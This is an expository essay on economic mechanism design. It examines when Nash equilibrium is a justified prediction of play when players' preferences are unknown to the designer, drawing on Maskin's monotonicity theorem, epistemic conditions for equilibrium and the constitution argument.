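# Justifying Nash equilibrium as a solution concept when the designer lacks agents' private information

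## The problem of predicting play when the designer does not know the players

Mechanism design is the part of economic theory that starts from a desired result and looks for rules under which self-interested people will bring it about. The designer may be a government deciding how to pay for a road, or the framers of a constitution choosing an electoral procedure. The best outcome depends on what the people affected want, which the designer does not know. To judge a set of rules in advance, the designer also needs to predict how people will act under them. A common prediction is Nash equilibrium, a combination of choices, one for each person, in which nobody can gain by changing only their own choice. Whether a combination is an equilibrium depends on everyone's preferences, so it is not obvious why people who may not know one another's preferences would reach one. Economists have offered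 two main defences of the prediction, both of which require some definitions first.

### An energy authority and two consumers

In his Nobel lecture, *Mechanism Design*, Maskin (2007) gives the example of an energy authority that must choose one energy source for two consumers, Alice and Bob. Alice cares mainly about convenience and Bob about safety, and how each ranks the four options depends on how much weight they give the future.

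| Rank | Alice, present-minded | Alice, future-minded | Bob, present-minded | Bob, future-minded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | gas | nuclear | nuclear | oil |
| 2 | oil | gas | oil | gas |
| 3 | coal | coal | coal | coal |
| 4 | nuclear | oil | gas | nuclear |

A player's *type* is what that player privately knows, which here is a ranking. The *state* is the list of all players' preferences. Maskin allows two states. In state 1 both consumers are present-minded, and in state 2 both are future-minded. The authority wants each consumer to get a first or second choice, which means oil in state 1 and gas in state 2. A *social choice rule* specifies which outcomes are desirable in each state, as the authority's goal does here.

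The authority cannot reliably learn the state just by asking the consumers. Suppose it asks both to name the state, chooses the better fuel for that state if they agree, and otherwise tosses a coin between oil and gas. Alice prefers gas to oil in both states, so she always names state 2, while Bob prefers oil to gas in both, so he always names state 1. The authority therefore tosses a coin every time and is wrong half the time.

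Maskin's alternative has Alice choose Top or Bottom while Bob, at the same moment, chooses Left or Right.

| | Bob: Left | Bob: Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Alice: Top** | oil | coal |
| **Alice: Bottom** | nuclear | gas |

This is a *mechanism*: a set of permitted messages for each player and a rule that assigns an outcome to every combination of messages. Dasgupta, Hammond and Maskin (1979), in *The Implementation of Social Choice Rules*, call it a "game form", because it becomes a game only once the players' preferences are specified. In state 1, Bob does better with Left whatever Alice does (oil instead of coal, nuclear instead of gas), and Alice prefers Top when Bob plays Left, so the outcome is oil. In state 2, Alice does better with Bottom whatever Bob does, and Bob prefers Right when Alice plays Bottom, so the outcome is gas. Each state has exactly one Nash equilibrium, and its outcome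 is the one the authority wanted.

A mechanism *Nash implements* a social choice rule if, in every state, its Nash equilibrium outcomes are exactly those the rule selects. The authority can use the table without knowing which state holds, but it has to trust that Alice and Bob will play the equilibrium.

### What a player has to know

Write g(m) for the outcome when the players send the list of messages m, mᵢ for player i's own message, m₋ᵢ for everyone else's, and uᵢ for how much player i values an outcome. The message mᵢ is a *dominant strategy* for player i if

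uᵢ(g(mᵢ, m₋ᵢ)) ≥ uᵢ(g(m′ᵢ, m₋ᵢ)) for every other message m′ᵢ and every m₋ᵢ.

A player with a dominant strategy needs to know only the rules and their own preferences. Nash equilibrium requires the same inequality for every player, but only at the messages m₋ᵢ that the others actually send. This is a much weaker condition on the rules, but it demands more of the players, since each must correctly foresee what the others will send. To work this out by reasoning, a player has to know the others' preferences.

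*Bayesian Nash equilibrium* extends Nash equilibrium to players who are unsure of one another's types. Each player has a plan that assigns a message to each of their possible types, and each plan is best on average given the others' plans and the player's beliefs about the others' types. Players don't need to know one another's types, but they need beliefs about them and a correct idea of the others' plans, which depend on the others' beliefs. Dasgupta and colleagues note that theorists therefore ordinarily assume all these beliefs are common knowledge among the players and the planner, meaning that everyone knows them, everyone knows that everyone knows them, and so on.

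The players have *complete information* when the state is common knowledge among them, though the designer does not know it. In Maskin's example, this requires no extra assumption, because there are only two states and Alice can infer Bob's ranking from her own.

The example changes if the two rankings can vary independently, which gives four states. When Alice is present-minded and Bob is future-minded, neither now has a dominant strategy. Alice prefers Top if Bob plays Left and Bottom if he plays Right, while Bob prefers Left if Alice plays Top and Right if she plays Bottom. There are two Nash equilibria, one giving oil, which is Bob's favourite and Alice's second choice, and one giving gas, which is Alice's favourite and Bob's second choice.

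If neither knows the other's ranking, they may reach neither Nash outcome. Suppose Bob is present-minded with probability 0.6 and Alice with probability 0.4, both know these odds, and each values the four ranks at 3, 2, 1 and 0. A present-minded Bob sends Left and a future-minded Alice sends Bottom, because those messages are dominant for them. If a present-minded Alice expects a future-minded Bob to send Right, she gets 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 1 = 1.6 on average from Top and 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 3 = 1.2 from Bottom. If she expects him to send Left, she still prefers Top. By the same arithmetic, a future-minded Bob sends Right. When these two types meet, the outcome is coal, which both rank third, below either Nash outcome.

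The authority's ignorance of the state is harmless in Maskin's version because the players know the state, but here they may not. Which messages form a Nash equilibrium depends on everyone's preferences. The designer knows none of these and each player may know only their own, yet the designer predicts that the players will send equilibrium messages. Maskin and Sjostrom (2002), in *Implementation Theory*, acknowledge that formal justifications of Nash equilibrium usually rely on each player having complete information. That assumption is reasonable for some small groups, but much harder to believe for the voters in a town. Serrano (2003), in *The Theory of Implementation of Social Choice Rules*, gives the example of a home owner and a contractor who both saw what happened during a renovation, even though no court could verify it.

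### Why dominant strategies are not enough

If every player always had a dominant strategy, players would not need to predict what the others will do, and the designer, as Dasgupta and colleagues put it, would need to understand nothing of their psychology beyond basic self-interest. But rules that give every player a dominant strategy are often impossible.

Leonid Hurwicz proved in 1972 that in an exchange economy with a large enough range of possible preferences, no rule can make truthful reporting dominant while leaving every trader at least as well off as without trade and always reaching a Pareto-optimal outcome, one where nobody could gain without somebody else losing. Gibbard proved in *Manipulation of Voting Schemes* (1973) that, whatever kind of messages players send, only a trivial game form can guarantee every player a dominant strategy for all possible preferences. Mark Satterthwaite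 proved in 1975 that if a voting rule can produce at least three outcomes and truthful voting is dominant for everyone, whatever strict rankings the voters hold, then one voter is a dictator.

Under narrower assumptions about preferences, some mechanisms do make truth-telling a dominant strategy. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Mechanism Design Theory* (2007) describes one, due to Edward Clarke and Theodore Groves, for deciding whether to build something such as a bridge when each person's willingness to pay does not depend on their wealth. Everyone reports a willingness to pay, and the bridge is built if the total exceeds the cost. Each person then pays the cost minus the sum of the *others'* reports. Truth-telling is dominant because a person's report affects whether the bridge is built but not the fee they would pay. However, the fees need not cover the cost. If a bridge costs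 90 and three neighbours value it at 40, 35 and 30, it is built because the total is 105, but they pay only 25, 20 and 15, which is 30 short of the cost.

Bayesian Nash equilibrium is another option, but Dasgupta and colleagues point out that a designer must know the players' beliefs about one another to construct a mechanism based on it, because the right rules usually depend on those beliefs. They also prove that if truth-telling must be an equilibrium for all possible beliefs, it must be a dominant strategy. This is because a player may be certain that the others have a particular list of types, and truth-telling can be best under every such belief only if it is best against every list of reports.

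Nash equilibrium is popular largely because it can be defined without reference to beliefs and permits many more social choice rules. According to Postlewaite and Schmeidler (2018), in *The Hurwicz Program, Past and Suggestions for the Future*, researchers did not find it particularly compelling but adopted it because it seemed the "least flawed" concept that gave interesting insights.

### Reporting one's own type gains nothing

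The obvious way to use Nash equilibrium would be to keep the simplest kind of mechanism, in which each player reports only their own type, and to ask merely that truth be a Nash equilibrium instead of a dominant strategy. Dasgupta and colleagues show, in what they call an "almost trivial" theorem, that this relaxes nothing. *If each player reports only their own type, and truth is a Nash equilibrium in every state, then truth is a dominant strategy for every player.*

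The proof takes a few lines. Pick any player i with true type tᵢ, and let the others send any reports at all, r₋ᵢ, true or false. There is a state in which player i has type tᵢ and the others' true types are exactly r₋ᵢ. In that state, by assumption, truth is a Nash equilibrium, so

uᵢ(g(tᵢ, r₋ᵢ)) ≥ uᵢ(g(t′ᵢ, r₋ᵢ)) for every false report t′ᵢ.

Player i's preferences depend only on tᵢ, and the outcome depends only on the reports, so the inequality holds whether or not r₋ᵢ is truthful. Since r₋ᵢ was arbitrary, reporting tᵢ is best whatever the others report, which makes it a dominant strategy. Conversely, a combination of dominant strategies is always a Nash equilibrium.

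The argument depends on the step "there is a state", which assumes that every combination of types can occur. Maskin's energy table shows what happens when some combinations cannot. Top and Left can be read as reports of being present-minded, and Bottom and Right as reports of being future-minded. With only two states, truth-telling is a Nash equilibrium in both but is not dominant, since a present-minded Alice would want to lie if Bob sent Right. With all four states allowed, truth-telling is no longer an equilibrium, because a present-minded Alice and a future-minded Bob who both report honestly get coal, and either could do better by lying alone.

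When types can combine freely, then, using Nash equilibrium lets the designer implement more rules only if players send messages other than reports of their own types. Dasgupta and colleagues construct a three-player rule that a mechanism with such messages can implement in Nash equilibrium, but that no mechanism based on players' reports of their own types can. In 1977, Groves and John Ledyard found mechanisms for economies with public goods that have no dictator and whose Nash equilibrium outcomes are all Pareto-optimal.

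For a designer who wants exactly one outcome in each state, the gain from using Nash equilibrium instead of dominant strategies is smaller than it first looks. Suppose the range of possible preferences is what Dasgupta and colleagues call "rich", as it is when every ranking is possible or when players have standard consumer preferences over bundles of goods. Then for any single-outcome rule that a mechanism can implement in Nash equilibrium, truth-telling can also be made a dominant strategy. Nash equilibrium helps mainly with rules that accept several outcomes in a state. One such rule accepts an outcome unless some alternative is strictly better for everybody. With three or more players, some mechanism implements this rule in Nash equilibrium, however varied their preferences.

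Maskin and Sjostrom describe a mechanism in which at least three players each announce the whole state, including everyone's preferences, and the planner ignores a single dissenter. Since no player can change the outcome alone, it is a Nash equilibrium for everyone to announce the truth, or for everyone to announce the same falsehood. Maskin's 1977 theorem gives conditions under which a different mechanism can eliminate the bad equilibria. But a player who knows only their own preferences cannot truthfully announce anyone else's. More abstract messages do not solve this problem, because a player's best message still depends on what the others send, which depends on preferences the player may not know.

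Economists have given two answers to this problem. One is the *constitution argument*, in which people fix the rules before they know their preferences. By the time they play, they have learned one another's preferences and can work out the equilibrium, which nobody could have done when the rules were written. *Subgame Perfect Implementation* (Moore and Repullo, 1988) gives the example of a club whose members design a constitution for future decisions.

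In the *adjustment argument*, which goes back to Hurwicz, players know only their own preferences and play repeatedly, each revising their message in response to the others' messages. If the revisions stop with each player's message a best reply to the others', the messages form a Nash equilibrium of the true state, even though no player knew that state.

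## What players must know to reach equilibrium the first time they play

People who use a mechanism only once have no earlier rounds to learn from, so any equilibrium messages they send must come from what they already know or believe. In *Epistemic Conditions for Nash Equilibrium*, Aumann and Brandenburger (1995) worked out what knowledge would be enough. They distinguish knowing the other players' payoffs (how much each values every outcome) from knowing that the others are rational (that each does what is best for them given their beliefs). Both differ from knowing what the others will do or what they expect.

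### Knowing what the others will do

In the simplest result, players' choices form a Nash equilibrium if each player is rational, knows their own payoffs and knows what everyone else will choose. This follows almost directly from the definition of Nash equilibrium, because each choice is best given the others. Players don't have to know each other's preferences, or even believe that the others are rational.

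Aumann and Brandenburger illustrate this with a game in which Rowena chooses C or D and Colin chooses c or d. Each gets 2 from C and c, 1 from D and d, and nothing otherwise. Rowena is sure that Colin will choose d, Colin is sure that Rowena will choose D, and both are right, so they are in equilibrium. Yet Rowena thinks there is an even chance that Colin is choosing badly, because she thinks he may well believe that she is equally likely to choose C or D. If he does, c would be worth 1 to him on average and d only ½. Both players would also prefer C and c, which is another equilibrium.

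Players are usually less certain than this. Aumann and Brandenburger call the probabilities that a player attaches to the others' choices a *conjecture*, and ask when conjectures form an equilibrium. They do so when every choice that others think a player might make is in fact best for that player, given her own conjecture. With two players, this holds if both know the payoffs, know that the other is rational and know each other's conjectures. Colin then knows Rowena's payoffs, her conjecture about him and that she is rational, so any choice he thinks she might make must be best against her conjecture. The same reasoning applies to any choice that Rowena thinks Colin might make.

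With three or more players, rationality and knowledge of one another's conjectures are not enough to guarantee equilibrium. Suppose Rowena and Colin each choose heads or tails, and Rowena wins if they match while Colin wins if they don't. Matt bets on the result by choosing West or East. West pays him 3 if they match and nothing otherwise, and East always pays him 2. In the only Nash equilibrium, Rowena and Colin each choose heads half the time, independently, so West is worth 1.5 to Matt and he chooses East. But if Matt thinks their choices are connected, so that they match with probability ¾, West is worth 2.25 and he chooses it, even though he still thinks each of them is equally likely to choose heads or tails. Aumann and Brandenburger construct beliefs under which this happens although all three players are rational and know one another's conjectures.

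They rule out such cases by assuming that the conjectures are common knowledge and that the players have a *common prior*, meaning that their beliefs differ only because they have received different information.

| | Players certain of one another's choices | Two players, uncertain | Three or more players, uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payoffs | each knows their own | everyone knows everyone's | everyone knows everyone's |
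| Rationality | everyone is rational | everyone also knows this | everyone also knows this |
| Expectations | everyone knows what the others will choose | each knows the other's conjecture | conjectures are common knowledge |
| Common prior | not needed | not needed | needed |

These conditions are sufficient but not necessary, since players can always "blunder" into an equilibrium. However, Aumann and Brandenburger give examples showing that the results fail if any condition is dropped.

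It is hard to see how people would know one another's conjectures. Aumann and Brandenburger suggest the case of a car buyer who has seen the salesman's statistics on how customers bargain, and so knows how he expects her to bargain. They do not rely much on this example, and it helps even less with a new mechanism, because nobody has statistics on how people play it.

### Why knowing preferences is not enough

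Players may form incorrect expectations even if they know the payoffs and know that everyone is rational. *Nash equilibrium and mechanism design* (Maskin 2011) gives the following game, with player 1's payoff first in each cell.

| | b₁ | b₂ | b₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| **a₁** | 0, 7 | 2, 5 | 7, 0 |
| **a₂** | 5, 2 | 3, 3 | 5, 2 |
| **a₃** | 7, 0 | 2, 5 | 0, 7 |

The only Nash equilibrium is a₂ and b₂. But player 1 may choose a₁ because she expects b₃. Player 2 would choose b₃ if he expected a₃, player 1 would choose a₃ if she expected b₁, and player 2 would choose b₁ if he expected a₁. This leads back to a₁, so every choice in the chain is best given some belief that a rational player could hold. Any of the nine cells is therefore possible, even if the payoffs and both players' rationality are common knowledge.

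These results therefore depend mainly on players correctly expecting what the others will do. Complete information lets players calculate which combinations of messages are equilibria, but they also have to expect one another to play a particular one.

Talking beforehand may not settle which equilibrium the players choose. Maskin borrows an example from Aumann in which two players get 9 each if both take a risk and 7 each if both play safe. If only one takes the risk, that player gets 0 and the other gets 8. Each player does better if the other takes the risk, whatever they do themselves, so each has reason to promise to take it even if they plan to play safe. A promise is therefore little evidence of what a player will do, and cautious players may both play safe.

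Maskin argues that Nash equilibrium is easier to justify in mechanism design than elsewhere in economics. Players in a mechanism have been told the rules, whereas competing car manufacturers are unsure what moves are available and when. The designer can also choose rules that have only one equilibrium, or whose equilibria all have good outcomes. That makes the players' task easier, but they still have to know enough to find an equilibrium.

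### When everyone agrees on a falsehood

Such rules are difficult to choose, as the example of a three-member committee shows. Members 1, 2 and 3 must choose a, b or c, and there are two possible states. Only member 1's ranking of the options differs between the two states.

| | Member 1 | Member 2 | Member 3 | Goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State S | a, b, c | a, c, b | b, a, c | a |
| State T | b, a, c | a, c, b | b, a, c | b |

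The members know the state, but the designer does not. A simple rule would be to ask everyone to name the state. If all say S, the outcome is a. If all say T, it is b. If they disagree, the committee loses its budget, which everyone considers worse than any of the three options.

When S is the true state, everyone saying S is an equilibrium, because anyone who said T instead would make the committee lose its budget. Everyone saying T is also an equilibrium for the same reason, although it gives b, the wrong outcome. Likewise, everyone saying S is an equilibrium when T is true.

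The members can know one another's preferences perfectly and still not know which report to expect. They may not expect honesty, because not everyone likes its result. In state S, member 3 wants b and would be glad if the others expected everyone to report T. Members 1 and 2 want a, but if they expected the others to report T, their best reply would be to report T too.

If the mechanism ignores a single dissenter, as in what *Implementation Theory* (Palfrey, 1995) calls an "agreement mechanism", everyone telling the same lie is still an equilibrium. To remove such equilibria, the designer has to reward someone for dissenting when the consensus is false, without tempting anyone to dissent when it is true.

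### Maskin's theorem

Whether this is possible depends on the social choice rule. Maskin proved that any rule that a mechanism can implement in Nash equilibrium must satisfy what economists now call *Maskin monotonicity*. An outcome selected in one state must stay selected in any state where it has fallen in nobody's ranking relative to any alternative. In symbols, suppose the rule selects x in state θ, and for every player i and every alternative y,

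uᵢ(x, θ) ≥ uᵢ(y, θ) implies uᵢ(x, θ′) ≥ uᵢ(y, θ′).

Then the rule must also select x in state θ′.

To see why, suppose some messages are an equilibrium in state θ and lead to x. Then no player can get an outcome they prefer to x by changing only their own message. If x does not fall in any player's ranking between θ and θ′, this is also true in θ′. The same messages are therefore still an equilibrium in θ′, and x must be acceptable there too.

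In his Nobel lecture, Maskin alters the energy example to show a rule that fails this test. Bob now has the same ranking in both states, and Alice always ranks gas first and oil second. She ranks coal above nuclear power in state 1 and below it in state 2. The authority wants oil in state 1 and nuclear power in state 2. Gas is the only source Alice prefers to oil in either state, and Bob's preferences don't change, so any equilibrium that gives oil in state 1 is also an equilibrium in state 2. No mechanism can therefore do what the authority wants.

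The committee's goal passes the test because a falls below b in member 1's ranking when we move from S to T, and b falls below a when we move from T to S.

Monotonicity is also nearly sufficient. Maskin's *Nash Equilibrium and Welfare Optimality* (1999, first circulated in 1977) shows that, with at least three players, every monotonic rule has a mechanism that implements it if the rule also satisfies *no veto power*, which means that the rule selects any outcome that everyone, or everyone but one, ranks first. This condition holds automatically when goods are divided among people who each want more, because no two people share a favourite outcome.

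It can matter in voting, however. The Borda rule, which gives an option more points the higher each voter ranks it, violates no veto power when there are more options than voters. Suppose there are three voters and four options, and each voter gives 4 points to their first choice, 3 to their second, 2 to their third and 1 to their last. If two voters rank *b* first and *a* second, while the third ranks *a* first and *b* last, *a* wins by 10 points to 9.

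Maskin's proof builds a mechanism that works for every rule satisfying the two conditions. In the version that Maskin and Sjostrom call the canonical mechanism, each of the n players announces an outcome, a state and a whole number from 1 to n, and three rules determine the result.

1. If everyone announces the same outcome and state, and the social choice rule selects that outcome in that state, the mechanism chooses it.
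2. If all but one player announce the same outcome and state, the dissenter gets the outcome they announced, provided that they would rank it no higher than the others' outcome if the others had named the true state. If not, the others' outcome stands.
3. In every other case, the players' numbers are added up and divided by n. The remainder determines whose announced outcome is chosen, with a remainder of zero standing for player n.

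Under rule 2, dissenters can obtain only outcomes they would not prefer if the others were telling the truth. So if a player gains by dissenting, the others must have misreported that player's ranking.

### The canonical mechanism in the committee

Write (a, S) for announcing outcome a and state S. The table gives the outcomes each member could bring about by dissenting alone.

| The other two announce | Member 1 | Member 2 | Member 3 |
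|---|---|---|---|
| (a, S) | a, b or c | a, b or c | a or c |
| (b, T) | a, b or c | b only | a, b or c |

Nobody gains by leaving a true consensus. Suppose S is true and everyone announces (a, S). Members 1 and 2 already have their favourite, and member 3 can only exchange a for c, which is worse. If T is true and everyone announces (b, T), members 1 and 3 have their favourite. Member 2 would prefer either of the other options but can get neither.

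Suppose S is true but everyone announces (b, T). Member 1 can get a by announcing it, because member 1 would prefer b to a if T were true. Since member 1 actually prefers a, the false consensus is not an equilibrium. Member 2 also wants a but cannot get it this way, because member 2 would prefer a to b even if T were true, so the request would not be evidence against T.

If T is true and everyone announces (a, S), member 1 can announce b and get it, because member 1 would prefer a to b in S. Member 3 also wants b but cannot get it, because member 3 would want b in either state.

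Rule 3 deals with equilibria in which the players do not agree. Whenever rule 2 or rule 3 applies, every player except possibly a lone dissenter could get their favourite outcome by announcing it with the right number. So the messages are an equilibrium only if at least n − 1 players already have their favourite outcome, which is then acceptable by no veto power.

Members 2 and 3 each have the same ranking in both states, so they can report the state truthfully only if they know member 1's ranking. Suppose S is true and both wrongly announce (b, T), while member 1 announces (a, S). Rule 2 still gives a, the right outcome, but these messages are not an equilibrium, because member 3 could get b by announcing (b, S) with a suitable number. The three announcements would then all differ, so rule 3 would apply. To choose that number, member 3 must predict the numbers the others will announce.

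Even members who know the state have to expect one another to report it. The canonical mechanism removes the false consensus as an equilibrium, but does not guarantee that members will play an equilibrium the first time they use it.

### Jackson's objection to integer games

Rule 3 is a *modulo game*. Other proofs use an *integer game*, in which players may announce any whole number and whoever announces the highest chooses the outcome. Both help eliminate bad equilibria because, whatever numbers the players announce, at least one player would want to change theirs.

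Suppose the committee members announce different outcomes and the numbers 1, 2 and 3. The total is 6, so member 3 decides. Member 1 can take over by changing 1 to 2, which makes the total 7. Member 2 can then change 2 to 3, which makes it 8, and member 3 can then change 3 to 1, which brings it back to 6. In an integer game, a player who wants to win may have no best message, because somebody can always name a higher number.

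Jackson (1992), in *Implementation in Undominated Strategies*, criticised such "tail-chasing" constructions. He assumed only that players avoid dominated messages, those for which another message is never worse and sometimes better. He found that mechanisms could then implement any social choice rule, under a basic condition on preferences, but this result came from integer games. Once he excluded mechanisms of this kind, the remaining mechanisms could implement only those single-outcome rules for which truth-telling can be a dominant strategy. He suggested that economists check their results for other solution concepts in the same way.

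Modulo games use a limited set of numbers, but the proof of Maskin's theorem above doesn't cover players who choose their messages at random. In the committee, suppose that S is true. Members 1 and 2 both announce a, and each tosses a coin to decide which state to name. Member 3 announces (b, S), and all three pick their numbers at random. Half the time, members 1 and 2 name the same state and rule 2 gives a. Otherwise rule 3 applies, and each member has a one in three chance of deciding the outcome, whatever number they pick. The wrong outcome, b, therefore occurs with probability ½ × ⅓ = ⅙. No member can do better by changing only their own plan, so this is a Nash equilibrium.

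Choosing a different finite mechanism does not always avoid this problem. Jackson constructed an example with two players and four options in which the social choice rule is monotonic, but every finite mechanism that works when players make definite choices also has a bad equilibrium in which they randomise.

*Börgers's Open Question Resolved* (2025) calls the objection prominent and studies what finite mechanisms can achieve if players repeatedly discard dominated messages. With only two possible outcomes, one player must be a dictator, but with three or more outcomes, mechanisms that use chance can implement some rules without a dictator.

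### A mechanism without integer games

*Maskin meets Abreu and Matsushima* (Chen, Kunimoto and colleagues, 2022) answers Jackson's criticism for settings where the designer can use lotteries and payments. It proves that a finite mechanism can implement a single-outcome rule in Nash equilibrium, including equilibria in which players randomize, if and only if the rule is monotonic. The result holds with as few as two players and does not require the "no veto power" condition.

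Each player reports their own preferences and, separately, a list of everyone's preferences. The mechanism picks two players at random and compares their reports. If their lists agree and the second player's report of their own preferences does not contradict the first player's list, the mechanism chooses the outcome that the social choice rule selects for that list.

A player whose own report contradicts the list may be a "whistle-blower", like member 1 in the committee. The mechanism then usually gives an outcome that the player would prefer only if the list were false. With a small probability, it instead holds a lottery that depends on players' reports of their own preferences. These lotteries make it strictly best for each player to report those preferences truthfully whenever the report might affect the result.

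Payments then make the lists truthful too. If my list and yours disagree about your preferences, but mine matches your separate report about yourself, you pay me. If mine doesn't match that report either, we both pay the designer. The payments outweigh any gain from changing the outcome, so if you are certain to report your own preferences truthfully, I will list them truthfully too.

Chen and colleagues show that in every equilibrium all the lists agree, nobody challenges them, the outcome is the right one, and nobody pays anything. With three or more players, a variant can make even the threatened payments as small as the designer likes, if the rule is monotonic without using payments.

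This removes the integer game, but only where players value money the same way whatever the outcome. Palfrey saw the older, more abstract mechanisms mainly as proofs of what is possible, not as practical proposals. Chen and colleagues' mechanism is better behaved, but it still requires the state to be common knowledge among the players, who must list one another's preferences.

If a designer will accept a very small chance of the wrong outcome, the players need less help in forming expectations. Maskin cites a 1992 result by Dilip Abreu and Hitoshi Matsushima, who showed that in many settings a mechanism can then leave only one outcome consistent with common knowledge of rationality. Players can deduce that outcome without already knowing what the others expect, which was impossible in Maskin's three-by-three game. But to deduce it, they must work out what the others would never do, which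 requires knowing what the others want.

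## The argument that rules are fixed before preferences are known

The constitution argument is meant to explain how players could know one another's preferences when the designer of the rules does not. In Moore and Repullo's example, the members of a club write a constitution, typically a voting procedure, for decisions they will face later. The same people design the rules and play under them, and they are ignorant of their preferences only while writing the rules.

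The argument has five premises.

1. People write the rules at a first date.
2. Their preferences about the decision take shape later.
3. Every player then learns every player's preferences.
4. Courts and officials cannot verify those preferences.
5. Nobody rewrites the rules.

If all five hold, the players have complete information about a game whose rules they cannot change. The designer can then judge the rules by their Nash equilibria in each possible state, provided the players also expect one another to play the same equilibrium.

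### What each premise contributes

The first two premises explain why the designer is ignorant and why one mechanism has to work in every state. Jackson's examples are long-lived institutions such as securities markets and elections. The people who wrote an exchange's trading rules or an electoral law could not know what traders or voters would want decades later.

The fourth premise explains why the club needs a mechanism. If a court could tell which state had occurred, the club's constitution could list the right decision for each state and the court could enforce the list. But Moore and Repullo assume that the members' preferences are *observable* but not *verifiable*, meaning that the members can see them but cannot prove them to an outsider such as a court. A court can still enforce a voting procedure, for instance by penalising a member who does not vote, because it can see who voted.

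Economists often give other reasons why contracts don't cover every case. Maskin and Tirole (1999), in *Unforeseen Contingencies and Incomplete Contracts*, mention the difficulty of foreseeing contingencies and the cost of writing them down. Moore and Repullo avoid relying on such reasons because a mechanism may also require a list of the possible states. People writing a constitution may need to know every preference that people could have, even though they don't need to know which ones people will have.

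The third premise lets the players work out which messages form an equilibrium. The fifth ensures that those messages produce the outcomes the players expect.

### Why not wait and bargain later?

Moore and Repullo also describe two separate firms, one of which supplies the other. After they sign a contract, the supplier's input prices and technology may change, and so may demand for the buyer's product. The firms want the price, quantity, quality and delivery date to depend on these changes, which both firms will see but a court will not.

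The parties could instead sign nothing and negotiate once they know their circumstances. They would probably reach an efficient deal, since each would know what the other had to gain. But by then it would be too late to encourage investment or to share risk, because a firm cannot insure itself against a loss that has already happened.

Suppose the supplier can spend 45 on tools that raise a component's value to the buyer from 40 to 100, and the component is worth nothing to the supplier. The tools add 60 in value, so they are worth buying. But if the firms bargain afterwards and split the gain from trade equally, the price will be 50 with the tools and 20 without them. The supplier would earn only 30 more by spending 45, so it does not invest.

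A contract signed beforehand could fix the price at 99 and let the buyer refuse delivery. The buyer would accept a component worth 100 and refuse one worth 40. The supplier would make 54 by investing and nothing otherwise, so it would invest. If this price gives the supplier too much of the gain, the supplier can pay the buyer a fixed sum when they sign.

Waiting can also cause trouble when each party learns something the other does not know. Crawford (1985), in *Efficient and Durable Decision Rules*, points out that bargaining over the rules can then reveal private information, which may limit what the parties can achieve. They avoid this problem by agreeing on a mechanism before learning anything.

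### How do players learn one another's preferences?

There are good reasons to write rules early, but they don't imply that the players will later know one another's preferences. By the time of a vote, a club member may have found out what she wants without anyone else finding out. The order of events explains why the designer doesn't know the players' preferences, but we need a separate assumption that the players know one another's.

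The assumption is plausible for a small partnership. For example, three dentists who share a practice might be deciding whether to buy a scanner. They would know one another's patients, working hours and debts, so each could make a good guess at how the others rank the options, though perhaps not at how they would rank every alternative a mechanism might offer.

It is also plausible when all the players can see the single fact that matters. Moore and Repullo give the example of a manager who designs an incentive scheme for a team without knowing the team's working conditions, which every employee knows. But shared knowledge does not guarantee the result the manager wants. If the scheme has one equilibrium in which everyone works hard and another in which everyone shirks, the employees may well choose the second.

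Complete information is a strong assumption, even in a club. If 20 members each strictly rank three options, there are 6²⁰ possible states, or more than 3,600 trillion. The members have complete information only if the true state is common knowledge among them.

The assumption is not credible in a national election. A voter knows how a few friends and relatives rank the candidates, and polls estimate each candidate's support. But a single vote matters only when the result is closer than a poll can reliably predict. Traders on a securities exchange may know even less, since they often don't know who they are trading with. Both institutions fit the first two premises well because their rules predate their users' preferences, but they don't fit the third.

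Moore and Repullo themselves recognise this limit. They write that when a planner decides on a public good, households usually know only their own preferences, so Bayesian Nash equilibrium is the appropriate prediction. They take the same view of auctions, monopoly pricing and many taxation problems. Maskin and Moore (1999), in *Implementation and Renegotiation*, suggest calling the players' rules a "constitution" when there are many players and a "contract" when there are few, and they concentrate on contracts. The argument's name therefore comes from the case of many players, where its third premise is least plausible.

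One way to weaken the premise is to assume that people know the preferences only of those around them. Maskin and Sjostrom describe a model by Luis Corchón and Ignacio Ortuño-Ortín in which society consists of local communities with at least three members each. Information is complete within each community, but the planner does not know what people in one community know about those in another. Takehiko Yamato proved in 1994 that a mechanism can implement a social choice rule regardless of what people know about other communities if and only if some mechanism can implement it in Nash equilibrium. Voters therefore don't all need to know about one another, but each must still belong to a group whose members know one another's preferences exactly, which is a strong assumption about neighbours in a city.

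### Reading the theory as a conditional

Maskin and Sjostrom also suggest that if we doubt that poorly informed players will reach a Nash equilibrium, we can read Maskin's theorem and later results more modestly, as "drawing out the logical implications" of complete information. The theorems then show what mechanisms can achieve if the players know the state, and leave open whether they do.

On this reading, elections don't contradict the theorems, because the theorems apply only to people who have complete information. But anyone who wants to use a mechanism must then find out whether its players have complete information, and the theorems cannot help with that.

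The negative results are useful even to a designer who doesn't know how well informed the players will be. A mechanism that works whatever the players know must work when they know everything. If a social choice rule is not monotonic, no mechanism can implement it in Nash equilibrium when players have complete information, so no single mechanism can implement it whatever they know. The positive results are less reassuring, because a mechanism that works for fully informed players may fail for less informed ones.

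### When players can renegotiate

Many mechanisms discourage players from sending the wrong messages by threatening an outcome that everyone dislikes, such as the loss of the committee's budget in the earlier example. But if the players know one another's preferences, they also know when they could all do better by ignoring the rules. Maskin and Moore ask why they would then accept the bad outcome instead of abandoning their contract and agreeing on something else. The third premise therefore makes the fifth harder to defend.

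Renegotiation can cause problems even if it never happens in equilibrium, because a punishment will not deter players who expect to escape it. Maskin and Moore give an example with two players and three options, in which only player 2's preferences depend on the state.

| Rank | Player 1, either state | Player 2, state S | Player 2, state T |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a | c | b |
| 2 | c | a | a |
| 3 | b | b | c |
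| **Goal** | | **a** | **b** |

Without renegotiation, the players can reach the goal by letting player 2 choose between a and b, because player 2 prefers a in state S and b in state T. But both players prefer c to b in state S. If they would renegotiate from b to c in that state, player 2 can choose b and end up with c, which is player 2's favourite.

No other mechanism would help. Suppose one did, and player 1 sends the message meant for state S while player 2 sends the one meant for state T. If the true state is S, player 2 must not gain from this mismatch. The mechanism must therefore give a, because b would turn into c, which player 2 prefers to a. If the true state is T, player 1 can create the same mismatch by sending the message meant for S. Player 1 will do so because a is player 1's favourite, and the players will not get b.

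The result depends on how the players would renegotiate. They also both prefer a to b in state S, and if they would replace b with a, the simple mechanism would work. Maskin and Moore assume that what the players would agree on is common knowledge among them. The players must therefore know one another's bargaining strength as well as one another's preferences.

Maskin's energy mechanism still works if the consumers can renegotiate. Coal is the only outcome in his table that both would ever want to replace, with oil in state 1 and gas in state 2. After those replacements, the only equilibrium outcome in each state is still the right one.

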